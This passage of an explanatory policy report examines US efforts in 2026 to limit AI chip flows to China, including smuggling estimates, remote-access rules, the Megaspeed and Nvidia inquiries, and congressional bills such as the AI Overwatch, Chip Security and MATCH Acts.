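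Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China during 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chris McGuire, a China specialist, wrote on 5 December 2026 that the most important purpose of that week's hearings had been to count the diverted chips, and that Huang "could not, or would not" provide a number (Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026)).

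Renting chips abroad was mostly legal until November 2026, so there was little reason for anyone to report it. The new BIS rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Park Ji-eun (2026) of the South Korean outlet iNews24 gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million from one data centre or a linked group. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

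12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is a little over a third of the cluster DeepSeek said it used to train V3. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for research and modest products, but it would need a licensed data centre to train a large model. The rule also exempts some commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia.

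The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had little to do with writing the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and ordered it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This suggests the administration was divided over how far to go.

Estimates of China's own chip production vary almost as widely as those of smuggling. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Bloomberg put that at roughly twice the 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, more than Kessler's maximum. If Huawei met its plan, output would be growing quickly, as Huang would expect under the controls. But Huawei had strong reasons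 to expand anyway, and the growth wouldn't show that selling China more Nvidia chips would have slowed it.

A 910C has about four-fifths of the processing score of an H200, so by that measure 600,000 of them would match about 480,000 H200s. If ByteDance and Tencent used their licences in full, they would add about 40% to that. This comparison ignores memory and software, where Nvidia is stronger. The committee is therefore right that licensed sales could add significantly to China's supply, although they have added little so far.

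### Whether Beijing wants them

In May 2026 Huang said that China had all the chips it needed, according to Fox Business, even though he wants to sell it more. If that were true, a ban would not help preserve America's lead, and sales would do little to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's hardware. But the smuggling, the rentals abroad and the H200 orders all suggest that Chinese companies still want more computing power than they can get at home.

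China's government is ambivalent about American chips. It appears to have rejected Nvidia's H20 and then allowed limited imports of the much more powerful H200 under its own licences. This looks like an attempt to relieve the chip shortage without taking customers from Huawei. If so, Lutnick's plan to make China dependent on American chips is unlikely to work, because Beijing can stop the imports once Huawei can replace them. The import limits also make a flood of legal Nvidia chips less likely than the committee fears.

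### Megaspeed

Smuggling became the centre of the dispute in the autumn of 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. McGuire, drawing on The New York Times, gives its early history. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

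Megaspeed had no customers at that point and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper.

None of this proves that Megaspeed moved chips to China. Renting them to Alibaba from a data centre in Malaysia would have been lawful under the rules of the time, unless Megaspeed was secretly a Chinese company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing rejects the allegations of espionage. But the timing of the transfer and Megaspeed's lack of money should have worried a careful seller.

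Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, according to McGuire, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. American rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them without a licence.

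### The inquiry into Nvidia

On 5 November 2026 Moolenaar, Brian Mast of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Rick Crawford of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence asked Jensen Huang for a private briefing on his dealings with Alice Huang and Nvidia's defences against espionage. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) called her "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset", a stronger claim than the reports that American officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. She and Jensen Huang had been in a relationship from late 2024 to early 2026, which mattered for security because she had ties to an Nvidia customer and he was lobbying for looser controls during that time.

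The chairmen gave Huang until 11 November to reply, and he resigned from Nvidia that day. On 12 November they wrote to Huang again, and also to Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. They called the affair "a prime example" of why Congress should pass new export control bills, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

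Nvidia's board at first refused to take Huang back, and its chair said it "does not intend" to, Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. On 22 November Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump said the attorney general had assured him the government knew of nothing showing Huang had broken the law.

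According to Nvidia's announcement, the board was "confident" that his return posed no national security risk, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government". Its independent directors had not finished their own investigation. The finding is therefore about as reliable as the word of the administration, which had just asked for that result.

The chairmen's complaint about Huang's memory is fair. In his interview on 1 December, which lasted nearly 12 hours, he said "I do not recall" 138 times, by Ruwitch's count in *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). The things he could not recall or did not know included how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made and why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

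Teter answered the last of these questions the next day. Nvidia had begun checking where its chips were after delivery, and Malaysia's government had blocked the company's access to one site. Teter then stopped sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). He could not remember how many servers remained unaccounted for.

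### Moolenaar's account of the interviews

Moolenaar published a summary on each day of the interviews, before the transcripts were released. His second, the Select Committee on the CCP's *NVIDIA’s Top Lawyer Deepens National Security Concerns* (2026), claimed that Teter had revealed a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" not to bring critical technology to the United States, as a condition of Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company.

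China's competition regulators could have blocked the deal because Mellanox had sales in China. To win their approval, Nvidia promised in 2020 that Mellanox's engineers would go on working in Israel, according to ABC News. The promise was not disclosed, though Teter preferred to call its terms "non-public". He thought the regulators were worried that Chinese customers would lose the technology if the work moved to the United States, and said Nvidia had meant to leave it in Israel anyway.

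Calling the agreement "secret" is therefore reasonable, but it was with a state regulator, and "with the Chinese Communist Party" is Moolenaar's interpretation. His wording could also suggest that Nvidia sent American technology abroad, when the technology was Israeli and stayed where it was. The agreement still matters because it gave a Chinese authority a say in where Nvidia could develop an important product. CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) reports that Chinese filings show the agreement helped state-controlled companies get around American export controls and buy thousands of chips. That would be much more serious than anything Teter conceded.

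Moolenaar also referred to "the Alice Huang smuggling ring" as though its existence had been proved. He said Teter had been unable to give "straight answers". Five days later, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), he and Mast thanked Teter for his "candor".

In that release, the chairmen said Nvidia contacted the US government after Alice Huang asked for information about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed. They also said Nvidia had helped Alibaba and other Chinese companies negotiate the security conditions for H200s. Teter told them he had been trying to act in Nvidia's interests but did not feel "great" about what he had since learned. If the chairmen's account is right, a suspected Chinese agent was able to use Nvidia's access to Washington for her own purposes, whether or not Huang realised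 it.

Moolenaar was half right about Huang's views. He wrote in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang Has Been Very Naive About the Challenge We Face From China* (2026) that Huang had stopped calling chip smuggling "fake news" and had begun to soften his opposition to legislation. Huang confirmed the first part two days later, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

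He was more guarded about legislation. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he called export compliance "essential to protecting national security" and said no company could stop smuggling alone, but he did not endorse any bill. He wanted the world's AI to run on American technology. He wrote that America should get the best chips first and in the greatest numbers, a position that leaves room for selling older ones to China. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it "believed" was diverting them. That statement does not cover diversion that Nvidia should have suspected, or chips that its customers resold.

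Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, accused Huang of selling out the country to keep Nvidia's share price high and warned that Democrats would soon have "a lot more subpoena power", according to Decoding Fox News's transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). Vice President JD Vance stressed on 7 December that Huang was not under federal investigation, but urged Congress to "get very serious about strengthening export controls", according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026).

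## How much the committee has changed the law

The administration can loosen its chip rules as quickly as it tightened them. A statute would be harder to undo, and the committee has spent much of 2026 pressing for one. The committee cannot write the statute itself, so its influence on the law is indirect and hard to measure.

### From recommendation to bill

The committee usually publishes a report and follows it with letters to officials and companies. Its members then sponsor or cosponsor bills that standing committees handle. In October 2025, for example, it reported that Chinese companies had bought about $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, and it asked for wider controls coordinated with allies. The later MATCH Act would impose such controls, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee had to take it up.

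Former members also pursue the committee's concerns after leaving it. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who sat on the committee in its first two years, is now a senator and the main sponsor of the Senate's AI Overwatch Act, which would limit chip sales to China.

| Measure | Main sponsors | Standing committee | The committee's part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Brian Mast (House); Banks and Elizabeth Warren (Senate) | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Moolenaar cosponsored it | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2027 NDAA |
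| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (House); Tom Cotton (Senate) | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Recommended location checks in April 2025; its leaders cosponsored the House bill | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2027 NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Michael Baumgartner (House) | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Investigated equipment sales in 2025 | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2027 NDAA |
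| GAIN AI Act | Banks and Warren (Senate) | None; the Senate added it to the defence bill directly | The proposal began in the Senate | Passed the Senate in October 2025; negotiators dropped it |
| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler (House) | House Foreign Affairs | Recommended limits on remote access in April 2025 | Passed the House; not law |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi (House) | House Oversight | Its leaders sponsored the bill | Not law |
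| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood (House) | House Oversight | LaHood is a member | Not law |

The last two bills follow most directly from the committee's complaints about DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act would have the government list AI models from hostile countries and stop federal agencies from using them, with some exceptions. The other bill would keep DeepSeek's app off government devices. Congress has passed neither, but it included a narrower measure in the 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's models from its systems.

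The GAIN AI Act came closest to limiting chip sales before 2026. Banks and Warren submitted it as an amendment to the defence bill, according to the Congressional Record (2025). It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed the defence bill, including the amendment, by 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). But negotiators dropped the measure while reconciling the House and Senate versions, after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, Lawfare reported.

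Senator Jim Banks's office says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales adopted GAIN AI's core principles. The rule protects American orders, but it also made it easier to sell the H200 to China, so it was a mixed victory for GAIN AI's supporters.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast's House bill and Banks's Senate bill share most of their text. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced on 30 April, would require a licence for every shipment of "covered" data-centre chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, starting on the day the bill became law. The requirement would also apply to buyers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of those countries. BIS could not issue a blanket licence.

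A chip is covered if its processing score is 4,800 or more, if its score is lower but its performance density is high, or if it moves data very quickly. Banks's bill also defines a class of more powerful "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every licence. These include any chip with a score of 21,000 or more, the limit BIS used in January. The H200, at about 15,800, would still be eligible for a licence.

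Data-centre chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 would face a stricter limit, a score of 4,800, which is less than a third of the H200's. Nvidia could therefore not respond by designing a new chip just below the old limit, as it did in 2022 and 2023. BIS could also no longer change the thresholds quickly. It would have to wait at least two years after sending Congress a national AI strategy, and then win a majority vote of an interagency committee.

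For the chips that remained eligible, BIS would have to send each proposed licence to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking at least 30 days before approving it. The period would be 60 days for licences sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is usually away for much of the time. BIS would have to name the buyer and the number of chips, and certify that:

- the buyer does not and will not support its country's military or intelligence services
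- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans
- the sale will not harm America's lead in total computing power
- the sale will not harm national security

The certification about computing power could be the hardest to give. Any sale to China narrows America's lead a little, so an official who read the condition literally might never be able to sign. Moolenaar had made the same point against selling the H200.

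Banks's bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department submitted its AI strategy, for which the bill set no deadline. In the strategy, the department would have to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Huang and the committee have argued about this for years, and an official answer would be useful even if it persuaded neither of them.

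The version for the defence bill is milder than Banks's original, which had no end date for the ban on the most powerful chips. By July the defence bill's ban had shrunk from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that Banks reposted. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026 and the ban began then, it would end in about June 2028, while he was still in office.

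Banks's July summary of the certifications mentions American supply, existing limits on users and remote access, but not the lead in computing power. The December version includes language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Senator Dave McCormick supported that language, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The ban would change little at first, because BIS already refuses almost all licences for Blackwell chips. But Trump could no longer reverse that policy as he did for the H200. Nvidia would also lose little at first. Faisal reports that it has stopped selling licensed H200s. It still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter, however, from less advanced chips.

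### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act covers chips after they leave the United States. The bill Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location. Sellers would also have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or with the wrong user. According to Faisal, the version for the defence bill lets the department choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

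One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic signature that another machine cannot easily forge. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip can be no farther away than

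5 × 200 = 1,000 km.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because cables rarely run straight and busy networks add delays. An inspector would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to look more closely, and would need several servers to narrow down the location.

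This method could detect a server moved from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese company renting the same server in Malaysia, since the chip would still be in its authorized location. The Chip Security Act therefore covers only part of the problem that Megaspeed raised, and the rest depends on remote-access rules such as the one BIS issued in November.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment in China, including equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with America's. U.S. controls on foreign-made goods give Washington some leverage over those governments.

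Because these machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, an outright ban on servicing could gradually disable equipment that Chinese factories already own. According to Faisal, negotiators softened this part of the bill, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. That would still give Washington a say over a large business, since ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

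The MATCH Act is the part of the package that best fits Ben Thompson's argument for selling China finished chips while making it harder for China to produce its own. It also addresses Huang's objection that chip controls encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, because it would make the factories Huawei needs to produce enough good chips harder to build and run.

### Objections and replies

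The technology industry opposes all three bills, though different companies have lobbied against each. Nvidia generally argues that controls help its Chinese competitors. It has also argued that hidden controls in chips would give hackers a way in. The hacking argument is stronger against a "kill switch" than against the Chip Security Act, because the act's location check does not require a remote off switch.

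Nvidia has since weakened its own case against tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. This suggests that some form of monitoring is practical, though Nvidia could still reasonably prefer a system it controls to one the Commerce Department designs.

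The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement might put off foreign buyers. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20 in 2025, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The act would give Beijing a better reason for suspicion, and perhaps a reason to favour Huawei.

Beijing also denounced the plan to add the bills to the NDAA as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act would certainly disrupt some supply chains, because it is designed to. But China itself limits imports of American chips, so it can't simply be objecting to governments interfering with the trade.

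FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI Overwatch bill, compares the bill's 30-day review to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. It also argues that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese customers for scarce chips.

Mast's version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the review period. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress can also block arms sales this way, but it never has. Mast's text also has no fast-track procedure to guarantee a vote within 30 days. The review would probably be more useful for exposing bad licences than for stopping them.

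The bill would still allow licences for H200s, so people who agree with Moolenaar that none should go to China could fairly call it too weak. Banks's office describes the bill as "codifying" Trump's controls, which implies that he is not trying to overturn the president's policy. His goal is more modest than the committee's, but it gives Trump less reason to resist the bill.

### Where the defence bill stands

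The House passed its version of the 2027 NDAA on 22 July 2026 by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk. *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that the vote on the $1.15 trillion bill was largely along party lines. The week before, Senate Democrats had voted against starting debate on their chamber's version because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a version that had only cleared the Senate Armed Services Committee.

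Senate leaders had meanwhile put the three chip bills in a manager's amendment, a package of changes they assemble before debate. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the bills in the final text. The last approval the bills needed was from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Scott first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He did so shortly before opening the hearing with Huang.

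Faisal wrote that, as of 4 December, the final text was not public, although Bloomberg expected it within days. Both chambers still had to pass it. The White House had not publicly backed the three bills, and Vance's call for stronger export controls did not commit Trump to any of them.

Outside observers thought the measures had a good chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures as much as a 65% chance. Negotiators could still drop or weaken one of them, as they did with GAIN AI.

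### How much credit the committee deserves

Outside chips, the committee's clearest success is the TikTok law. In March 2024 its leaders, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi, wrote and introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell the app or lose access to the American market. They built support in both parties and found a standing committee willing to move quickly. That committee, House Energy and Commerce, approved the bill unanimously two days after it was introduced, and it became law in April. Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

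Supporters also credit the committee with early work on three other issues, where its role is harder to separate from everyone else's:

- **Biotechnology.** Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced the BIOSECURE Act in January 2024 to keep federal money away from certain Chinese biotechnology companies. Congress enacted a softer version in the 2026 defence act, without naming the companies in the original bill.
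- **Small parcels.** In 2023 the committee drew attention to how the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu used an exemption that let parcels worth up to $800 enter duty-free. Trump ended the exemption for China in 2025, as part of a much wider tariff policy.
- **Outbound investment.** The committee pressed for limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and Congress put a law on this, the COINS Act, in the 2026 defence act, as FDD Action noted. But President Joe Biden had already ordered some limits in August 2023, four months before the committee published its main recommendations.

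Sceptics say the committee duplicates the work of standing committees, and the chip bills partly support that view. Mast wrote the House's AI Overwatch Act, and House Foreign Affairs advanced it in January 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act*). House Foreign Affairs later advanced versions of the other two bills. Moolenaar, a cosponsor, welcomed the Overwatch vote (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*). One endorsement credits Mast, Moolenaar and Crawford together (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*), which seems about right.

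The committee has a stronger claim to having chosen the right subjects early. Twenty months after its DeepSeek report, several of its recommendations had made progress. A bill close to passing included location checks on chips, BIS had adopted limits on remote access, and the Pentagon had orders to exclude DeepSeek's models. But none of these ideas was the committee's alone. For example, the Center for a New American Security had proposed security features for AI chips in early 2024, and the House had passed a bill on remote access that year.

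The Nvidia inquiry had less to do with the bills than its timing suggests. All three were in the Senate manager's amendment by mid-July 2026, almost four months before the chairmen first wrote to Huang about Alice Huang. Lawmakers of both parties had already been working on them for months.

The inquiry probably made a difference later. GAIN AI had passed the Senate but failed when Nvidia and the White House lobbied the negotiators. By November 2026, Nvidia was in a much worse position to lobby again. On 12 November, the day after Huang resigned, Speaker Mike Johnson said he saw a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The scandal itself may have been the main cause, since reporters had uncovered the relationship before the chairmen asked about it. Still, the committee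 helped turn a scandal about one executive into an argument for legislation and helped get Huang to answer questions under oath.

### Whether to renew it

The House will decide in January 2027 whether the committee continues. The simplest way to keep it would be to renew the current order in the new rules package, as Republicans did in 2025. The new Speaker would then choose a Democratic chair. Khanna is an obvious candidate because he is the senior Democrat, though he would be investigating a company based in his district.

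Democrats could also keep the committee but change its instructions, perhaps putting more emphasis on the administration's own dealings with China and Nvidia, which the chair could use subpoenas to investigate. Giving the committee power over legislation would address the complaint that it only makes recommendations, but it would take authority from standing committees, whose members would have to vote for the change.

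If the House does nothing, the committee expires. Any of the chip bills that had become law would stay in force. Under the AI Overwatch Act, BIS would send proposed licences to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, and the select committee would have no formal role in reviewing them even if it survived. The standing committees could also take over much of the Nvidia inquiry, since House Foreign Affairs already shares it. The main loss would be a staff that works only on China and can follow a subject such as DeepSeek across chips, data, investment and military use, which the standing committees divide among themselves.
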